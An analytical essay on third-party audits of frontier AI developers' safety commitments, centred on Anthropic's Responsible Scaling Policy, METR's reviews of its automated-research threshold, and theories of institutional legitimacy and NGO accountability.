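# Third-party audits of AI developers' safety commitments and what would make them legitimate

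## What is audited, who audits it, and against what

A third-party audit of an AI developer's safety commitments checks whether the developer does what it has publicly promised to do about the risks of its models. The auditor is neither the developer nor its business partner, works from a stated standard, and sees information that the public does not. The companies in question are frontier developers, the few firms that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AI auditing is not yet an established profession. Most checks so far rest on private agreements between a developer and an outside group, and these agreements differ considerably in what the group may see and publish.

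### What developers promise

In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect the models from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. In May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries went further at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed in September 2026.

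Developers now make their safety commitments mainly in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three follow a similar plan. The developer names a kind of catastrophe it wants to prevent, describes the level of capability at which a model could plausibly contribute to it, tests its models for that capability, and states what it will do when a model reaches that level.

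Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers four such dangers: help for people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, help for well-funded teams that want to make new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. It also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve each report and decide how to act on it.

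### One threshold, from definition to decision

The threshold for automated research, for example, is based on the worry that AI systems that speed up AI research could bring on all the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them.

Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, which it calls "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues.

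Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, and the gains compound. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A developer moving at double speed would then make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

No single test measures the risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its models, based partly on a survey about how they were being used. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of AI models, reviewed the argument and found it inadequate because the survey sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared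 since the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

The next report appeared in August and described the position as of 15 July. Anthropic put the acceleration just under the threshold of a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the unredacted report that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet reached the threshold.

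METR published a second, more ambitious study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises their best guess, which was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. The threshold falls in the middle of that wide range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

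Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a prospectus for its planned share sale that it had determined the threshold to be met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 2 November it had told them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This account comes from Zinner's newsletter article, which has a bot as co-author but quotes the filings directly. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that relays the American site Gizmodo, gives the same two dates and describes the same change. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom.

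Anthropic plans to respond to meeting the threshold by logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for signs of trouble, pursuing ambitious security research, and examining its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It is less clear what the threshold requires immediately. Some of the firmest duties in the policy, including a compulsory outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. Yet a day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the technical document for its newest released model that it did not consider that model to have crossed the threshold. Because the threshold was treated as met on the basis of an expectation, and no released model has crossed it, people could disagree about when those duties begin. Anthropic has told investors that it is still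 "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic, the developer, wrote the definition, gathered the data, made the determination and will decide what follows from it. METR examined part of the evidence and published its disagreement, but this did not bind Anthropic.

### Audits and their relatives

People use "audit" loosely for many kinds of checks. These checks differ in who does them, what access the auditor has, what standard the auditor applies, and who the findings are for.

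| Kind of check | Who does it | Access | Standard | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | An organisation with no business tie to the developer | Internal records, systems and staff | A stated standard, such as the developer's policy, a law or industry practice | Outsiders who rely on the developer's claims |
| Evaluation | The developer or an outside tester | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | A set of tasks and a score | Researchers, and whoever decides on release |
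| Red-teaming | Staff, contractors or members of the public who attack the system | The model and its safeguards | Whether the attack works | Engineers who repair the weakness |
| Certification | An accredited body | Documents, interviews, site visits | A published norm, such as ISO 27001 for information security | Customers, who usually see only the certificate |
| Internal audit | The developer's own staff | Potentially everything | The developer's own rules | Executives and the board |
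| Public rating | A research or campaign group | Mostly public documents | The rater's own criteria | The general public |

The categories overlap, and an audit may include evaluations and red-teaming. But testing a model cannot replace checking a company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the company's classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models. Someone testing the public product would probably have found the filters working. To discover the gap, an outsider would have needed to ask where else the models were used and to see the records.

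Auditors also distinguish between first-, second- and third-party checks. A first-party check is one the developer makes of itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an example. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. It then built an automated system, compared the results itself, and marked the goal as complete in October. The work may be excellent, but nobody outside the company assessed it. A second-party check comes from someone with a business relationship to the developer, such as a large customer that inspects a supplier before signing a contract. Such a customer has good reason to be strict about its own risks but little reason to look into anyone else's. A third-party check comes from someone outside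 the transaction between developer and customer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what a third-party check of these companies should be. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' claims about the safety and security of their models, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would therefore check whether a developer's claims are true and judge whether its practices are good enough. For the second task, the paper proposes using the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice as standards. It also calls for audits to cover the whole organisation, including models that only employees use, and proposes a scale of assurance levels to show readers how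 much confidence an audit deserves. Staff of METR and of the testing company UL Solutions helped write the paper, and both organisations could expect a larger role if the proposal succeeded.

Few existing checks meet this definition. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, commented for METR on another part of the August report. They worked only from the report that Anthropic gave them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. A review on those terms tests whether a company's reasoning is coherent, but can do little to check the underlying facts. METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data came much closer to an audit, but that study examined how fast research was accelerating and did not cover most of the policy's other promises.

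### A standard that its author can rewrite

An auditor of a safety framework may have only the developer's own text to check against, and the developer can change that text. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write.

Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under the policy provides a small example. The company reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it responded by clarifying how to count the interval and extending it to six months. It had also failed to design some tests around a safety margin in the policy, and it amended the policy to acknowledge this. Anthropic disclosed both lapses voluntarily and gave sensible reasons for the changes (rushing tests makes them worse). But an auditor applying the amended policy a year later would have found no breach in either practice.

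The February 2026 rewrite raised the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safety measures would keep risks below acceptable levels. If the measures were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional pledge.

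Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the danger to the world depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The current policy therefore makes any duty to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also hold back if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

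In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also thinks the new policy's exact wording matters less than usual, because flexibility is its basic principle. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It values the new reports and roadmap but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting, and it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to a promise that a company would not keep in practice.

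GovAI's point about candour is fair, but it does little to help an auditor. Someone who relied on the old pledge wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop, whereas an auditor working from the new text can report only whether Anthropic has followed a policy with different requirements.

Anthropic issued four more versions of the text between February and July, and some of the changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, has been able to request external reviews and must approve the choice of reviewer. Two of the versions changed the threshold for automated research. The July version clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. This clarification took effect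 one week before the August report's coverage ended, so METR was measuring against a threshold that had only just changed. The change does not look like an attempt to avoid the threshold, since Anthropic declared it met four months later, and the company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic does limit its own freedom to some degree. The board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes each new version with a record of the differences, but no outsider has to agree to a change. About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though that review will not judge substantive outcomes. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate.

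### Who the auditors are

Three kinds of organisation do this work or have offered to. Non-profit evaluators such as METR study dangerous capabilities and publish what they can. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although developers give it free access to their models. Commercial firms, including established product-testing companies, sell assessments and certificates. Government institutes, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain, test models with public money and usually with the developers' consent. Some outside assessors have recently begun working temporarily inside developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes including this arrangement in legislation.

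METR saw more of Anthropic's internal data than almost anyone outside the company. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder for others to check.

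He may well be right about the danger. But the people who bear the risks of these models did not choose METR, have never seen the figures its conclusions depend on, and cannot repeat its analysis. Any audit that uses confidential information will leave them in much the same position, and they will need a reason to accept the auditor's word.

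## What makes an auditor legitimate

An auditor is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its judgements, even when they did not choose it and dislike what it found. They need not think every judgement is correct. The losing side in a lawsuit can believe the court made a mistake and still have good reason to accept the ruling because of how the court reached it. People who cannot see the evidence behind an AI audit are in a harder position, because the losing side heard the evidence at trial.

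### Belief and good reason

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate" for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. A survey could show whether an auditor is legitimate in the sociological sense, but not in the normative one.

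Most sociological research on organisations starts from *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which defines legitimacy as a general perception or assumption that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of its society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, drops "desirable" to avoid confusing legitimacy with status or reputation. A famous research group, for example, could have high status and a good reputation and still be the wrong body to audit a company.

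Suchman distinguished three grounds on which people accept an organisation. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, so a developer might welcome an auditor whose report helps it win customers. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the organisation does and how, so an auditor might earn it by publishing its methods and refusing payment from the companies it examines. Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity. People take the organisation for granted and do not consider doing without it, which is how most investors regard the yearly audit of a company's accounts.

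Acceptance is easiest to lose when it rests on self-interest and hardest to lose when people take it for granted, according to research summarised in Black's (2008) *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*. No AI auditor is taken for granted yet, and it would have both benefits and drawbacks for the public if one were. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of a food company that shoppers take for granted while a state agency regularly inspects it. Without those inspections, the company's standing would be more secure, but shoppers would be less protected.

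Organisations can also cultivate belief in themselves. Black describes how they choose which groups to please and associate themselves with bodies that people already respect. An auditor could do all of this without finding out anything about a developer. Eyal (2025) criticises sociologists for deriving legitimacy from shared beliefs, and argues that they should study what makes people more likely to comply with a rule. For an auditor, that would mean checking whether developers hand over their records when asked. Their cooperation is worth measuring, but a developer might cooperate fully because the auditor is harmless.

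### Standards for a body that nobody elected

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a normative standard for institutions that affect people everywhere but answer to no single electorate, and they found several simple standards inadequate. The consent of states is not enough, because a tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, and they keep it as a presumption. But poor democracies have little choice but to join the WTO, officials far removed from any voter make many of the decisions, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. A worldwide vote would need a worldwide political community, which does not exist.

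An AI auditor is in a similar position, because an epidemic that began with a model's advice would spread beyond the developer's home country. Keohane later adapted the standard to situations that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public, which fairly describes the setting of most AI audits.

Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as a right to rule, which needs adapting here because most auditors don't give orders to anyone. Their definition is useful for its idea of a content-independent reason, which is a reason to comply with a rule whether or not one approves of it. For example, a member who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason to keep them. Someone who relies on a legitimate auditor would have a similar reason to accept its findings without checking them, based on how the auditor works. An auditor that could also stop the release of a model would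 come closer to ruling and would have to meet a higher standard.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard includes three criteria for judging an institution's conduct. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of basic human rights. Most auditors would easily meet this criterion, though one that discovered a grave danger to the public and kept quiet because its contract required silence might not. Comparative benefit means that no feasible alternative would do the job significantly better. An AI auditor would have to establish more than developers' own reports and public ratings already do, and would have to compare reasonably well with a government inspectorate. Institutional integrity means no gross mismatch between what an institution professes and what it does. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall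 Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s systematically relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An auditor that was lenient with its biggest client would have the same fault.

Outsiders can rarely check these things directly, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest looking at whether the institution withholds information, which is easier to observe. They compare the outsider to someone buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic examine it, the buyer may reasonably assume the worst. This test works less well for AI audits, because honest auditors also have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as instructions for getting around a safeguard against biological weapons. An auditor can still publish the terms on which it worked, including who paid, what the company refused to show, and whether the company could veto the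 report.

Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms on which an institution is held accountable. Their example is the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries. An auditor could likewise apply a developer's flawed policy correctly. Other evaluators, journalists and academics would then have to examine the auditor's choices and explain them to everyone else. Buchanan and Keohane expect such scrutiny to influence behaviour even when each group knows only a little, because insiders cannot predict who will combine the information.

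Black studied regulators with no basis in law, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry. She aimed to explain how such bodies gain acceptance and left open when they deserve it. She grouped the claims people make about a regulator's legitimacy under four headings, which would translate roughly into the following demands on an AI auditor.

| Kind of claim | What it concerns | What it would require of an AI auditor |
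|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | Written rules and fair procedure | A published method, applied consistently, with a chance for the developer to reply |
| Justice | The ends that the body pursues | Attention to the dangers that matter most to the people at risk |
| Functional | Expertise and results | Staff who understand the models and find real faults |
| Democratic | Who takes part | A say for people outside the industry |

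The demands for expertise and representation can conflict. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and a committee of those people would not represent the public. The Forest Stewardship Council tries to balance different interests by dividing votes among social, environmental and economic members. ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures, partly to satisfy different groups, and ended up with little legitimacy with anyone, according to a study that Black cites.

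Separating standard-writing from auditing could ease the conflict. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2024) proposes a standing board to develop and update audit methods. The paper argues that both the people who benefit from a model and the people it harms should be represented when the board discusses what to audit, and observes that the people harmed rarely are now. Specialists could still carry out the audits.

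Acceptance also depends on an organisation's role. Black points out that people may accept a non-governmental organisation as a lobbyist but not as a regulator. Similarly, METR could be respected by everyone as a research group and still lack the standing to decide whether a company has kept its safety commitments.

### Three imagined auditors

Legitimacy is different from accuracy, trust, legality and consent, though it is easily confused with them. Each of the following auditors has at least one of those four qualities but lacks legitimacy.

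To be legitimate, an auditor needs to be accountable as well as accurate. Suppose that an organisation called the Oracle audits every frontier developer and is never wrong, but it announces only its conclusions, its members are anonymous, and nobody can question or dismiss them. The public has no way of knowing that its findings are accurate. A long run of confirmed predictions might eventually give people reason to believe it on matters of fact, although it is hard to confirm a finding about a catastrophe that did not happen. But an auditor also judges whether safeguards are good enough, which depends partly on how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Being right about the facts does not entitle the Oracle to settle that for everyone else. It is unaccountable because the people affected cannot learn its reasons, dispute its standards or remove it if it starts to go wrong.

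Consent, trust and a clear basis in law are not enough to make an auditor legitimate. Suppose citizens elect an auditor in a fair vote, under a statute that gives the office full powers, and the winner is widely trusted but cannot tell a sound test from a worthless one. An elected parliament can keep its authority through many foolish decisions because voting is a fair way for people who disagree to settle what to do, but voting cannot establish what a model is capable of. The elected auditor lacks the competence to do that and would fail the test of comparative benefit, since people who relied on its reports might be worse off than people who had none.

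Finally, suppose a company hires a competent, honest auditor whom it can dismiss at any time. Her reports are all true, and the engineers who work with her trust her. But people outside the company see only a favourable report by someone whose income depends on the company, and a dishonest auditor could have written the same report. If she wrote an unfavourable one, the company could replace her, and the public would lose her when it needed her. She lacks independence that outsiders can verify and that does not depend on her character or the company's restraint. How often real auditors in her position give in to pressure is an empirical question, but even if none did, outsiders could not tell from a favourable report whether its auditor was honest.

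### An argument in five premises

A legitimate auditor would have to avoid all of these failures. The case that a third-party audit could do so has five premises:

1. A developer owes the people exposed to its risks an account that they cannot obtain alone.
2. An auditor can be answerable to those people.
3. The auditor can be independent enough of the developer.
4. The auditor can establish whether the developer's claims are true.
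5. The auditor's findings can have consequences.

If all five premises are true, a third-party audit of safety commitments can be legitimate, even if no existing audit is. None of the imagined auditors illustrates the fifth premise, but an auditor whose excellent reports nobody acts on would.

Premise 1 is a moral claim about the developer, while premises 2 to 5 are about what an auditor can do. If premise 1 is false, a developer may offer or withhold an audit as it pleases, and the public has no grounds to complain about the audit's quality.

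### Does a developer owe the public an account?

According to Buchanan and Keohane, who draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone who claims a right must identify an interest, show that it is important enough to put others under a duty, explain why they owe that duty to the claimant, and show that fulfilling it would significantly protect the interest.

A claim to an account of AI risks can be justified in the same way. The interest at stake is physical security, which is among the least controversial human rights. Its importance is hard to dispute when developers' own safety frameworks discuss biological and chemical weapons. The developer owes this account to the people at risk because it creates the danger by building the model and knows more about the danger than they do. The account would protect them if it led someone to correct a fault sooner. This last step is the weakest because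 an account protects no one if nobody can act on it, so premise 1 depends partly on premise 5.

Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. Asking AI developers to explain the risks they themselves create is not duty dumping, as asking them to pay for the world's hospitals would be. Developers have also publicly promised to limit those risks, and anyone who invites others to rely on a promise takes on some duty to show that they are keeping it.

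People have a stronger claim to an account of the risks others impose on them when the possible harm is greater and when it is harder for them to find out about the risk themselves. Drivers don't owe each pedestrian a report on their brakes, but they have to pass a test, and many countries also require regular inspections of their cars. Pedestrians rely on both without seeing the results.

The risks of frontier models are very hard to discover. Tests of the public product, for example, would probably not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. Publishing every internal record would not solve the problem either. Buchanan and Keohane argue that information supports accountability only if people can get it without unreasonable effort or expense, someone has compiled and interpreted it, it reaches those who are supposed to judge, and they are motivated to use it. Most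 people could do little with millions of lines of raw logs, and some of the contents would be dangerous to publish. A third party with access to the confidential records could help with both problems by reporting on them in plain language.

Some object that only governments may demand such an account, because democratic governments are elected, can weigh safety against other public interests, and can compel a company to answer, while METR and similar groups appointed themselves. This is a serious objection to letting these groups enforce a company's duty, but it does not show that the company has no duty. A borrower still owes a debt even though the lender may not break into the borrower's house to recover it.

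Governments also represent only some of the people at risk. A person in Kenya or Peru has no vote in the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Buchanan and Keohane consider this neglect of outsiders a deep flaw in democracy as people ordinarily conceive it. Even a government that wanted to protect everyone would need information from outside, and Buchanan and Keohane recommend that independent groups do the monitoring and legislatures impose the penalties. A private auditor may ask questions and publish what it learns without anyone's mandate, as a newspaper may. But the objection does show that an auditor needs public authority before it can force a company to open its records or stop the company from releasing a model.

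Another objection is that people consent to the risks when they buy the product, since they know that models can go wrong and can go elsewhere if they distrust a developer. This is a fair answer for some dangers, but a purchase expresses only the buyer's consent. A bank that wants an AI system to process loan applications can insist on inspecting it first, and if it doesn't, it can hardly complain that it wasn't informed. But people who die in an epidemic may never have used the model that helped to start it.

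Even purchasers may consent to less than they appear to. They cannot meaningfully agree to a risk nobody has described to them. Consent also has to be substantially voluntary, and Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state joins the WTO voluntarily when staying out would harm it so much. An employee whose firm requires her to use a model, or a small business whose competitors all use one, may not be much freer. Better information would make purchasers' consent more meaningful, so anyone who thinks buying amounts to consent has a reason to want developers to give an account.

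Premise 1 still holds after these objections, but in a limited form. A developer owes the people it exposes to serious risks enough explanation for them to judge whether it is keeping its promises. It does not owe them its trade secrets, and their right to an explanation does not include a veto.

### Whether strength in one premise can make up for weakness in another

Buchanan and Keohane treat their three criteria as "counting principles," an idea they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. The more criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, but no criterion is strictly necessary. An institution without integrity might still be legitimate if it gave important protection to basic rights and the alternatives were worse. Similarly, people might have good reason to accept a flawed AI audit for the time being if nothing better were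 available and the auditor were willing and able to correct its faults.

Black cautions that different forms of accountability satisfy different people, so one cannot simply replace another. An audit that replaces a democratic forum may reassure people who care about prudent management without satisfying those who wanted a say.

An auditor's overall score depends heavily on whether the premises can compensate for one another. Suppose we score an auditor from 0 to 1 on premises 2 to 5, giving it 0.9 for answerability, independence and consequences but only 0.1 for its ability to establish the truth. Averaging the scores, which assumes that strengths can offset weaknesses, gives a seemingly respectable 0.7. Multiplying them, which lets a very low score on any premise ruin the whole, gives about 0.07, close to complete failure.

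Multiplying an auditor's scores seems more accurate when one of them is very low. An auditor that cannot establish anything gives the public nothing to act on, however independent it is, and an auditor under the company's complete control adds little to the company's own word. Above some minimum, it makes more sense to let a high score offset a lower one. Company funding might matter less if a public body chose the auditor and only that body could dismiss it. Weak legal penalties might matter less if insurers raised their prices after a bad report.

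The minimum for consequences is harder to set. Buchanan and Keohane define accountability to include the ability to impose sanctions. Black asks only that the recipient's response to an account make a practical difference to the conduct of whoever gave it. By her definition, METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research threshold may already have had a consequence, since Anthropic declared the threshold met soon afterwards. But the company had signalled this beforehand, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the review made any difference.

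A legitimate audit needs an auditor that is both independent and well informed. A developer may give deep access to an auditor it trusts, but the auditor then loses some independence because it has to keep that trust. Another auditor may stay independent by refusing all dealings with the developer, but then it sees only what the public sees. Evidence that one auditor is independent and another is well informed therefore doesn't show that any auditor can be both.

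## Accountability to stakeholders: the frameworks of non-governmental organisations

According to premise 2, an auditor can answer to the people exposed to a developer's risks, even though those people neither chose the auditor nor pay it. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as Oxfam and Amnesty International have faced the same difficulty for decades. When a relief agency distributes food, donors pay for it but do not eat it. The families who receive the food did not elect the agency's directors, and they usually cannot go to another agency if the food is bad.

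*Accountability, Strategy, and International Non-Governmental Organizations* (Brown and Moore, 2001) contrasts NGOs with ordinary businesses. When customers buy a firm's product, they both fund the firm and show that they value what it makes. An NGO takes money from one group and serves another, so it can prosper while failing the people it exists to help. A non-profit that audits AI developers has the same problem, because its donors might be pleased with reports that do nothing for the people at risk.

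The companies and governments that NGOs criticised also wanted to know whom the NGOs represented and how they knew what they claimed. In 1995, Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation, in the deep Atlantic, and alleged that it held 5,000 tons of oil. As Grant and Keohane recount in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Greenpeace eventually had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. By then the campaign had badly hurt Shell's reputation. An AI auditor that wrongly accused a developer could do similar damage, and if the evidence was confidential, no outside body could correct the error.

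### Upward, downward and horizontal accountability

In 1996, the development scholars Michael Edwards and David Hulme defined accountability as the means by which people and organisations report to a recognised authority and have to take responsibility for their actions. *NGO Accountability from an NGO Perspective* (AbouAssi and Trent, 2016) quotes this widely used definition. It does not specify who the authority is, and writers on NGOs usually group the possible authorities by the direction in which accountability runs.

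Upward accountability is to donors and governments, which control an organisation's money or permission to operate. Downward accountability is to the people the organisation's work is supposed to help and others it affects. Horizontal accountability is to peers, often through a shared code of conduct. *Towards a reflective accountability in NGOs* (Ebrahim, 2007) records another use of "horizontal", for public agencies that check one another. METR, for example, answers upward to its donors and, in practice, to the developers whose data it needs. It would answer downward to anyone a dangerous model could harm, and horizontally to other evaluators.

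The directions reflect the usual balance of power, since a donor can stop paying, while a villager can rarely do much to an NGO. *Accountability in practice* (Ebrahim, 2003) reviewed five mechanisms that NGOs use: reports and disclosure statements, performance evaluations, participation, self-regulation, and social audits, in which an organisation examines its effects on society. It found that NGOs had concentrated on answering to donors and had done much less to develop ways of answering to the people they served. A few years earlier, a study by Bain, quoted in *NGDOs as international advocates*, had called downward accountability the "Achilles heel" of the NGO movement. Both assessments are more than twenty years old, and some NGOs have since done more to consult the people they serve, but the sector had already been talking about empowering the poor for a long time when the assessments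 were made.

In *Accountability myopia*, Ebrahim (2005) disputes the common assumption that more accountability is always better. He warns against treating it as short-term rule-following, which can crowd out the learning that evaluation is supposed to produce. Someone who must send a funder proof of success every year has little reason to look for failures, and even less to write them down. Ebrahim also warns against considering each accountability relationship separately. An NGO has limited staff, so time spent on a donor's report reduces the time they have for work in the village.

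The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group came to a similar view of its own institution. Its *Learning from Evaluation* lists several immediate reasons why staff learned so little from evaluating their own projects, such as evaluations that come too late, but ultimately blames the priority given to accountability. Gent, Crescenzi and colleagues, in *The Reputation Trap of Ngo Accountability*, argue that the regular reports and short funding cycles donors favour can have unintended effects. *A study of accountability in two organizational learning frameworks*, however, found that accountability helped people learn in one of the Royal Air Force's systems in Britain and hindered them in another.

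An AI auditor could easily have this problem. If METR's donors judged it by the number of reports it published, it would have good reason to write several short reviews of developers' documents and avoid anything like its eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Many of the American and Japanese NGO leaders consulted for *Strengthening the Accountability of International Non-Governmental Organizations* (Moore, Brown and Honan, 2003) feared that responding to outside demands would make their organisations perform worse. Leaders have an obvious interest in being left alone, but the harms the paper describes are real, and include lost time for managers, lost initiative, and a gradual shift from pursuing the organisation's purpose to pleasing its overseers.

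### Who is entitled to an account

Grant and Keohane define accountability more strictly than Edwards and Hulme do. Their definition requires that some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether those others have met the standards, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability in this sense works after the fact, by exposing and punishing what someone has done, although the prospect of punishment may also deter. A veto over a future action belongs instead to a system of checks and balances.

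They then distinguish two models of who has this right. The delegation model gives it to those who entrusted the organisation with its power, and the participation model gives it to those affected by the organisation's decisions. Voters in a democracy belong to both groups, so the distinction makes little practical difference there. It matters a great deal at the World Bank, because governments created and fund the Bank while poor people live with the results of its loans. Bank officials are therefore right under the delegation model when they complain that NGOs answer to nobody, and NGOs are right under the participation model when they complain that the Bank does not answer to the people it affects.

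The public has delegated no power to an AI auditor that set itself up. The auditor's donors can withdraw their money, but Grant and Keohane accept this as delegation only "in this very limited sense". They also point out that people who look for accountability only where power was delegated will overlook companies, NGOs and other bodies that gained influence without permission. The participation model gives the people at risk a claim on the auditor, but does not explain how billions of people could exercise it.

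Part of the answer may lie in another distinction that Grant and Keohane make, between agents and trustees. Agents are supposed to do what the people who appointed them want, whereas trustees have duties attached to an office and must use their own judgement in carrying them out. Judges are the clearest example of trustees, because their duties sometimes require them to rule against the government that appointed them. An auditor should likewise report what the evidence shows, even if its donors, the developer or a frightened public would prefer something else. The people at risk could still hold it to its duties, such as investigating carefully, declaring its interests and correcting mistakes, without telling it what to find.

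But a self-appointed auditor, unlike a typical trustee, has no appointer who can remove it for misconduct. A legislature or a public body could take on that role by appointing auditors or deciding who may audit.

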